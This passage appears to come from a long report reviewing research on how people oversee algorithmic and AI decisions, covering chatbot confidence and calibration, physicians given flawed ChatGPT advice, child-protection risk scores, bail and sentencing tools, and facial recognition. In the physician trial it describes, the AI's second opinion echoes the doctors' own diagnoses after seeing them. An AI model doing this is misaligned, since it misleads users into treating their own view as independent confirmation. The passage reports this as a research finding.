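The recruiters did this without seeing anyone's gender, since Jobindex hides names, photographs and dates of birth in its search results. Kaya and Bogers think that recruiters may have been aiming for variety, consciously or not. The AI may also have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs, in which case hiding these details would have made the recruiters fairer than the AI. Either way, by judging candidates one at a time, they seem to have reduced a bias they couldn't detect directly. Unlike the participants in the American experiment, they were choosing between people with different qualifications, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

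The ratio has a serious limitation, though, because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job. If few women in the database are electricians, a list of electricians will have a low ratio even if the AI treats every electrician fairly. The recruiters clearly contacted more women than they would have by following the AI's ranking, but we can't tell from these figures how many of those women the AI had wrongly overlooked.

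## Noticing when a system is unreliable

The Danish recruiters made an AI's lists fairer without knowing where it went wrong. But users who want to focus on the cases an AI handles badly first have to recognise them. The AI's scores tend to show just as much confidence for unfamiliar cases as for familiar ones, so users have to rely on other signs, such as how unusual a case looks or how sure a chatbot sounds.

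### Defendants younger than those in the training data

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) was an early test of whether people rely less on an AI when a case is unlike its training data. Participants predicted whether US defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or the profession of the person in a short biography.

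The researchers trained simple models only on defendants over about 25, or only on longer biographies, then tested them on younger defendants and shorter biographies as well. In each task, 1,296 participants recruited online each judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. Some saw the AI's predictions with the important features highlighted, and others did not. The table shows how often the AI and people working alone were right.

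| Task | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest or missed court date | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first two tasks, so the models were nearly useless for young defendants. This kind of AI bias comes from leaving people out of the training data.

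Participants agreed with the AI about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. In the first task, they were also less likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. However, agreement also fell among participants who never saw the AI's predictions and so can't have been reacting to them. Their own guesses must have matched the predictions less often. In the reoffending task, the fall was not significant in two of the three groups who saw the predictions. The evidence that people noticed a problem is therefore fairly weak.

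With biographies, people did not rely on the AI less when the case was unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues think this may be because short biographies gave participants less information, although people working alone were more accurate on the short ones.

So people sometimes relied on the AI less when they should have, but this helped little. People and AI together did not do significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases in any of the tasks. Letting participants change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed did not help them reject the AI's errors, though in the two defendant tasks it made them more likely to call the AI useful. It also made them more likely to say that age (in one task) or race and sex (in the other) had influenced their decisions.

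### Warnings about unusual cases

Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) is about how people rely on models under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule connecting them to the right answer stays the same. A user could cope with such a shift by deviating more from the AI's prediction in unusual cases.

A later study, *Warnings and Endorsements*, found that people don't distinguish enough between familiar and unusual cases when adjusting an algorithm's numerical predictions. Participants who faced a mixture of the two adjusted the predictions for both by similar amounts. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who faced only one kind. People may therefore be able to learn how far to trust an algorithm in general, but find it hard to change that trust from case to case.

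In a second experiment, the software warned participants when a case had values outside the normal range of the training data, which reduced their distance from the best prediction by 35%. Endorsing familiar cases reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, people would still be about 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind of case.

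That is a good result for such a simple measure. Most participants in the face experiments could not work out a system's weaknesses from its training data, but here the software compared each case with the training data for the user. However, it can only make the comparisons its developer specified. A patient's age, weight and blood pressure might each be ordinary even if the training data contains hardly anyone with that combination. A warning about inputs also would not have revealed the badly chosen target in the algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for illness.

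### What calibration means

Chatbots accept almost any question, so it is harder to define a normal range of inputs for them. A chatbot could instead show users how likely each answer is to be right.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, half of them easy for it and half hard, and two people read the answers.

| Questions | Right answers | Chatbot's confidence | Ann's confidence | Ben's confidence |
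|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 45 | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 50 hard | 30 | 60% | 95% | 75% |

The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident and 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Ann's confidence in the 100 answers averages 95%, but only 75 are right, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help him decide which answers to check, because he is 75% confident in every one.

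The AUC measures this other ability. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the 75 right answers, 60% are to easy questions, compared with 20% of the 25 wrong ones. The chatbot's AUC is therefore

0.6 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.70

Ann and Ben both have an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Someone who has to catch a chatbot's errors needs a high AUC more than good calibration.

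### What readers infer from a chatbot's prose

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and researchers can use the probability of the answer it gives as a measure of its internal confidence. Users don't normally see this number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the confidence of people who saw only the chatbot's text. The 301 US participants read questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were spread evenly from low to high model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

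The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers of their ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the chatbots say that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence closely matched how sure the chatbot said it was. Readers were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at picking out the right ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the chatbot gave only its answer and how sure it was.

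Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers were better calibrated on these responses and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that matching the wording to the model's confidence would help, although no participant used a chatbot that did so consistently.

Participants' own knowledge did not help much. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the chatbot was right 39% of the time. But most of them had no expertise in the subjects. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates studies of whether people doubt an AI's output, check it or rely on it. Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured doubt. Users who can look up an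 answer have much less need to judge it by how it is written.

These models are old, and newer ones are right far more often. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 for models' confidence on realistic factual questions across the studies it reviews, which is not much better than the figures Steyvers and colleagues found. Readers may also become less watchful as errors become rarer, so they may not have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

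An accurate confidence figure may not be the most useful one. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people had to identify immature blood cells called blasts, before and after a phase in which they saw an AI's output. One group saw overly cautious probabilities, another saw corrected ones, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. Seeing the overly cautious probabilities improved people's calibration, meaning that their confidence better matched their accuracy. Perhaps people tend to be overconfident, and seeing cautious estimates makes them less so. If so, a designer might have to choose between showing users accurate figures and showing them the figures that lead to the best judgments.

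### From one right answer to the next

People also judge a chatbot by how it handled earlier questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

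For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. They were more likely to change them after a wrong answer than after a right one, and when the model failed an easy question, they expected it to do worse on hard ones. These would be sensible ways to judge a person, but a language model can have odd gaps in its abilities. In one example, Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a simple sum. In another, it kept track of football players swapping positions and then failed an almost identical puzzle.

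To see how much this matters, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their answers. The score for each question, before averaging, was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is how much more it matters to avoid trusting a wrong answer than to trust a right one. A user who relies on the model only when at least 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers estimated b using a small language model trained on the survey.

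GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1 and the worst when α was 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

However, the gap between models was tiny. At an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people, on average, doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. On those questions, people put GPT-4's chance of being right at about 62%, compared with 61% for the best-scoring model, the much smaller Alpaca. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 gives fewer wrong answers for people to trust. More importantly, for all eight models, people on average expected a right answer to the questions the model got wrong. But they had seen only one earlier answer, and a regular user would know more.

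Experience with one topic may not help much with another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) used data on some topics to find the best way to combine human and AI judgments, then applied the same formula to a topic it had left out. The relationship between human and AI judgments could change from topic to topic in ways that were hard to predict.

### When the AI agrees with the user

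Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. This makes sense for users who are usually right. But it cannot expose errors that they share with the model, and a chatbot's agreement may be very weak evidence that it is right if the chatbot has already seen the user's opinion.

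*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently. It answered first in one group, and the physicians answered first in the other. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

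In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first and 48% of the time when it answered second. The physicians' answers had apparently influenced the AI, so a physician who took its agreement as confirmation would partly have been relying on their own opinion. Still, seeing the AI's second opinion raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

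### Trained physicians and flawed advice

Training might help users notice when a chatbot is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial from Lahore of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of instruction on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got correct recommendations for all six cases, while the other got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of them.

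| | Correct advice | Three of six recommendations wrong | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors did not discourage physicians from using it. The reasoning scores are averages over all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points.

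The Lahore trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from physicians missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The Michigan trial avoided this problem by also measuring clinicians' accuracy without AI. Everyone in the Lahore trial had been trained, so it can't show whether training helps, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

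### A traffic light for each recommendation

A second Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning about particular recommendations would help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone's advice contained errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

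According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, the researchers planned to base the signal on confidence ratings of the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendation, so only two of the three raters were different models from the one being rated.

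Suppose that ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. The table shows some possible results.

| Situation | Three confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models doubt the advice | 85%, 70%, 60% | 72% | Red |
| One model notices an error | 98%, 98%, 75% | 90.3% | Orange |
| No model notices an error | 98%, 97%, 96% | 97% | Orange |
| All three models are certain | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

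Averaging hides a useful warning in the second row. The third row is worse because the light is the same as for most correct advice.

Whether the signal works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If three models each overlook 20% of errors independently, all three will overlook the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all overlook the same errors, the figure is 20%. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

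The trial was a fairly easy test in this respect because the researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. In ordinary use, it would often rate its own answers using the same reasoning that produced them, and would probably be too confident.

Physicians saw the test accuracy and the traffic light together, so it is also unclear which of the two helped. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's advice if they had been told either its success rate or its error rate. The test accuracy could therefore have made physicians more cautious about all the advice. That caution would help when half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, but less so with a chatbot that is usually right.

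A green light could also make people less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The Lahore researchers planned to keep a standard safety warning on screen even when the light was green, but physicians might soon stop reading it.

### Chatbots that decline to answer

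A chatbot could decline to answer when it is unsure, instead of showing its confidence. But its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means losing more than half of the valid answers. Out of 100 questions, such a chatbot would originally get 75 right and 25 wrong. After the change, it would answer only about 39, two of them wrongly, and decline the other 61, including about 38 it would have got right.

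Few people would want to use a chatbot like that for everyday questions, and most leading models rarely decline to answer, according to the same paper. A hospital might accept the trade-off for questions about drug doses. Even then, people have to respond sensibly when the system gives no answer. The clinicians in the experiment on hidden predictions left more conditions untreated than those who worked without AI.

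Declining to answer can also affect groups unequally. If a chatbot has less information about diseases in one group of patients, it may decline more of their doctors' questions. Those patients would be safer from wrong answers but would get less help from the chatbot.

### Whether confidence signals address bias

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that false statements, bias and several other chatbot failures are forms of miscalibration. One example is a chatbot that fills a Black character's speech with a few stereotyped slang words, although Black Americans speak in many ways. On this view, better calibration should reduce bias as well as error.

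Whether people notice that a system is unreliable depends on whether developers check its calibration for each group. Suppose that a chatbot is 90% confident in each of 1,000 diagnoses. It is right for 828 of 900 patients in the majority (92%) and 72 of 100 in a minority (72%). It is right 90% of the time overall, so it appears perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 18 percentage points for the minority. A doctor who trusted the 90% figure would be misled mostly about minority patients.

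The Lahore traffic light has the same weakness. If all three models learned too little about how a disease looks on darker skin, they could all be confident in the same wrong diagnosis, and the light would encourage the physician to accept it. If some of the models were unsure about such patients, more of their recommendations would get a red light, and physicians could correct individual cases without learning of the pattern. The trial's planted errors were flaws in clinical reasoning, and its main result was an average over all six cases. The trial is therefore evidence that the signal reduces the harm from errors, but not that it reduces bias.

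A hospital that used such a signal could record how often each group of patients got a red light. A higher rate in one group would be a reason to investigate, but equal rates would not rule out bias, because no red light appears when all three models make the same mistake.

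## Child-protection workers and judges who can overrule a risk score

The Lahore traffic light signaled when physicians should doubt a recommendation. Officials who use risk scores seldom get such a signal, but many regularly overrule the scores. Some also have their own information about each case. Researchers have studied the results of these overrides in child-protection agencies and courts.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

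Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls from people who think a child may be in danger, and decide which families the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. The original version made two predictions for each child: the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home, and the chance of another call about the child. Workers saw only the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, although workers could still decline if a supervisor agreed.

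The tool looked up each family's history in the county's databases when the call came in. A technical fault made some lookups wrongly return zero, so a family's past contact with child protection could be left out of the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

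| Calls | Proportion investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls marked mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |

Workers were good at recognising families whose scores were too low. Among calls that the tool should have marked mandatory, they investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. These investigations usually seemed worthwhile. Among investigated families shown a score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

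Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families who had correctly received the same scores. They also investigated most of the families that the tool had mistakenly marked for mandatory investigation, though some of these families' correct scores were only slightly below the cut-off, and they may have needed a visit.

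Workers could do this because they had heard the caller's allegations and could open the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

Workers could correct an error without suspecting one. Suppose a worker reads the records, forms an estimate on the same 20-point scale and averages it with the displayed score. If two families both have displayed scores of 12 but the second should have had 18, the worker might estimate 12 and 18, which gives averages of 12 and 15. The worker is then more likely to investigate the second family, even without noticing anything odd about its score. Workers did not correct the errors simply by ignoring the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory mark, up from 58%.

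### Why correcting cases did not reveal the fault

The tool showed a score without the reasons for it, so a faulty score looked like one the worker merely disagreed with. Workers often disagreed with the scores, and declined to investigate a third of the calls marked mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had listed the tool's inputs. A worker who had just read about three earlier investigations would probably have noticed a zero next to "previous investigations". But workers might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and so corrected fewer errors.

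Workers could not learn from results either. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that workers heard nothing more about families after making a recommendation, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. The county was better placed to find the fault, because it could have compared the tool's inputs with its own records, or looked for families with long histories and low scores whom workers kept deciding to investigate.

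### Whether workers narrowed the racial gap

In 2022, a team led by Hao-Fei Cheng reported that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then sent the team better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
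|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still held with the new data, but the finding about accuracy did not. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. With the new data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

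Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The hypothetical rule in the bottom row would also mean more investigations, since it covers every child the tool rated high-risk, or 58% of all children, whereas workers investigated about 47%. The higher rate does not explain the whole difference in disparity, because Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16% under the workers' actual decisions. But the racial gap in workers' decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced. Workers may have kept the tool's disparity out of their decisions mainly by continuing to decide much as they had before.

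Rittenhouse and colleagues instead asked whether the tool changed racial disparities in workers' decisions. They compared 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019, before and after its introduction. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring calls, where investigation was usually the default, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Workers seem to have started investigating high-risk white families they would previously have left alone. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-risk calls lasted.

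Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes. Still, the two studies are compatible. The workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's recommendations would have been, and the tool's default made those decisions less unequal than before.

Neither gap measures bias directly, because more children in one group may really be in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. That gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. But they counted a child as maltreated if the authorities later placed the child in foster care, and that decision can be biased too.

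### A randomized trial in Colorado

Hospital records can measure harm independently of a child-protection agency's decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home within two years. The trial included 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020.

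The tool relied mostly on a family's history with child protection and had no information about the current allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, which was just significant (p = 0.046).

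The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose different children. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits afterwards than those not investigated when teams lacked the score. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

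Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. When teams had the score, their notes were somewhat more likely to mention custody, siblings and recent changes. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases. The score may also have worked partly as a reminder to consider the family's history, whatever number it showed.

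The trial's results on race are encouraging but uncertain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and the reduction is no longer significant.

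The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. There was no sign that the rule would have reduced harm more than teams using the tool did. The workers' judgment seems to have limited a disparity in the tool, and the tool may also have limited a disparity in their judgment.

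### What nobody learns when a judge detains someone

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. These often include money bail, which the defendant has to post to leave jail. Risk scores predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges often override the recommendations that come with these scores, but it is hard to tell whether they are right to, because a defendant who is kept in jail has no chance to miss court or be arrested again.

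Suppose 100 defendants have the same score and the software recommends releasing them all. A strict judge detains 20, and 16 of the 80 people released miss court or are arrested again. If 12 of the 20 detained would have done the same, the judge was good at spotting risk. If only four would have, the judge did no better than picking 20 names at random, since that is the same 20% rate as among the people released. The court's records look identical in both cases because they don't show what the detained people would have done if released.

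Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a partial solution. Suppose a lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants, detains only five, and sees 25 of the other 95 miss court or face a new arrest. That is 15 more releases and nine more failures than the strict judge had, so the additional people failed 60% of the time, and the strict judge was right to worry about them. If the lenient judge had seen only 19 failures, the additional people would have failed just 20% of the time. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge released, and it can't be used to estimate how often the five people whom both would detain would have failed.

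*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used nearly random assignment to study bail judges' overrides of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the study included 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people.

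Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but they used it differently. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor and harsh with low-risk people accused of something serious. A model trained to imitate these judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their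 day-to-day inconsistency.

Judges can learn about only some of their mistakes without statistics. If a defendant commits a serious crime after release, everyone involved is likely to hear about it, but nobody finds out that a detained defendant would have behaved well. This gives a cautious judge a reason to override recommendations to release and little evidence when an override was wrong.

### Kentucky's recommendations to release

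Changing who gets the blame can make judges more lenient. In June 2011, a new policy in Kentucky recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the change. The risk calculation stayed the same, so a larger difference between the two groups after June 2011 would suggest that the recommendation itself had an effect.

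The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which complicated the analysis. Albright estimated that they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low-risk, so the score gave them no new information. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if something goes wrong.

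The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the reform's first months. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The early gains may have faded, and some of the people released without bail might have been able to pay it.

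The racial gap grew for two reasons, according to an earlier paper by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more.

The difference between counties would have widened the gap even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants. In one, 80 are white and 20 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 80% of the time. In the other, 20 are white and 80 are Black, and judges follow it 40% of the time. Then 72 of the 100 white defendants benefit from the recommendation, but only 48 of the 100 Black defendants do.

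### Sentencing in Virginia and Maryland

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges did use the score, according to a 2019 version of the study, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they also systematically departed from the recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the score's influence declined over time.

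A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Some of these departures may have been reasonable. A sentence is meant to punish, deter and prevent reoffending, so a judge can depart from a risk score without disagreeing with its prediction. The racial difference is harder to justify, although judges may have been responding to facts about the cases that the researchers could not see.

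Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which judges always followed the tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumed that the people judges had imprisoned would have reoffended as often as people with the same scores who stayed out of prison. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, the simulation underestimates the additional crime.

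Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentences that state guidelines recommended, much as the fault in Allegheny produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Albright cites what appears to be the same study for the finding that mistakes in both directions affected sentences, so the judges corrected the mistakes only partly.

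### A randomized trial with a judge in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomized field trial of risk scores in court. In a randomly chosen share of the 1,891 cases, the court had the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors to predict misconduct before trial. Decisions in those cases agreed with the assessment's recommendation about 70% of the time. But having the assessment made no significant difference to how often the court was too lenient or too harsh, overall or by race or gender.

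The assessment may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. If each half of the trial had about 945 cases and 30% of defendants had a bad outcome, the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 6 percentage points or more. Grimon and Mills also point out that the trial evaluated a single judge, which is a serious limitation when judges differ so much.

The tool may have had little to add to the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial estimated that the tool's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judge's unaided decisions, mainly because they called for unnecessary cash bail. An official who overrides a tool like this is more likely to be right than one who overrides a more accurate tool. Whether an official should defer to a score depends on how good the official's judgment and the score are, which an override rate doesn't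 measure.

### Separate information and personal discretion

Allegheny's workers corrected wrong scores because they had a correct copy of the facts that the software had lost. Colorado's teams knew the current allegation, which the tool never received. Bail judges also see information that a score leaves out, but it did not improve the decisions of most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues. Extra information seems to help when it predicts the outcome and the official gives it about the right weight.

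Even in Allegheny, the workers showed only that they could catch a computing error, because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as correct if it was what the software should have calculated. The workers would have had more trouble catching a bias in the records themselves. If officials had recorded more about poor families than about rich families who behaved the same way, both the tool and a worker reading those records would overestimate the risk to poor children. The caller's account might help, but callers can be biased too.

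Discretion let the workers use what they knew, but it also let Kentucky's judges treat Black and white defendants with similar scores differently. Making overrides harder restricts both. In Allegheny, the default for high scores narrowed the racial gap, but it also required workers to get a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory mark the tool had given by mistake. An agency could instead let people override freely, ask them to record which fact the tool had missed, and then check whether those facts predicted anything.

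A court can look for some forms of bias by comparing how often judges override the same recommendation for Black and white defendants with the same score. It can do this without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. If the rates differ, the court can use the gap to decide which judges' reasons to read first, though the gap would not prove prejudice because the defendants could differ in ways the score leaves out.

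## Police officers checking facial recognition matches

Allegheny's workers corrected wrong scores because they had facts about a family that the software had lost. A police officer checking a facial recognition match has no such advantage at first, because the officer is comparing the same two photographs the software compared. The officer has to investigate further to find independent facts that could show the match is wrong, such as the suspect's height or an alibi.

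### From a camera still to a suspect

An officer starts with a "probe" image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software turns the face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates of known people. The software then lists the most similar faces, leaving out any that score below a threshold.

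UK forces run these searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, chose the software, which comes from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system reports around 25,000 searches a month.

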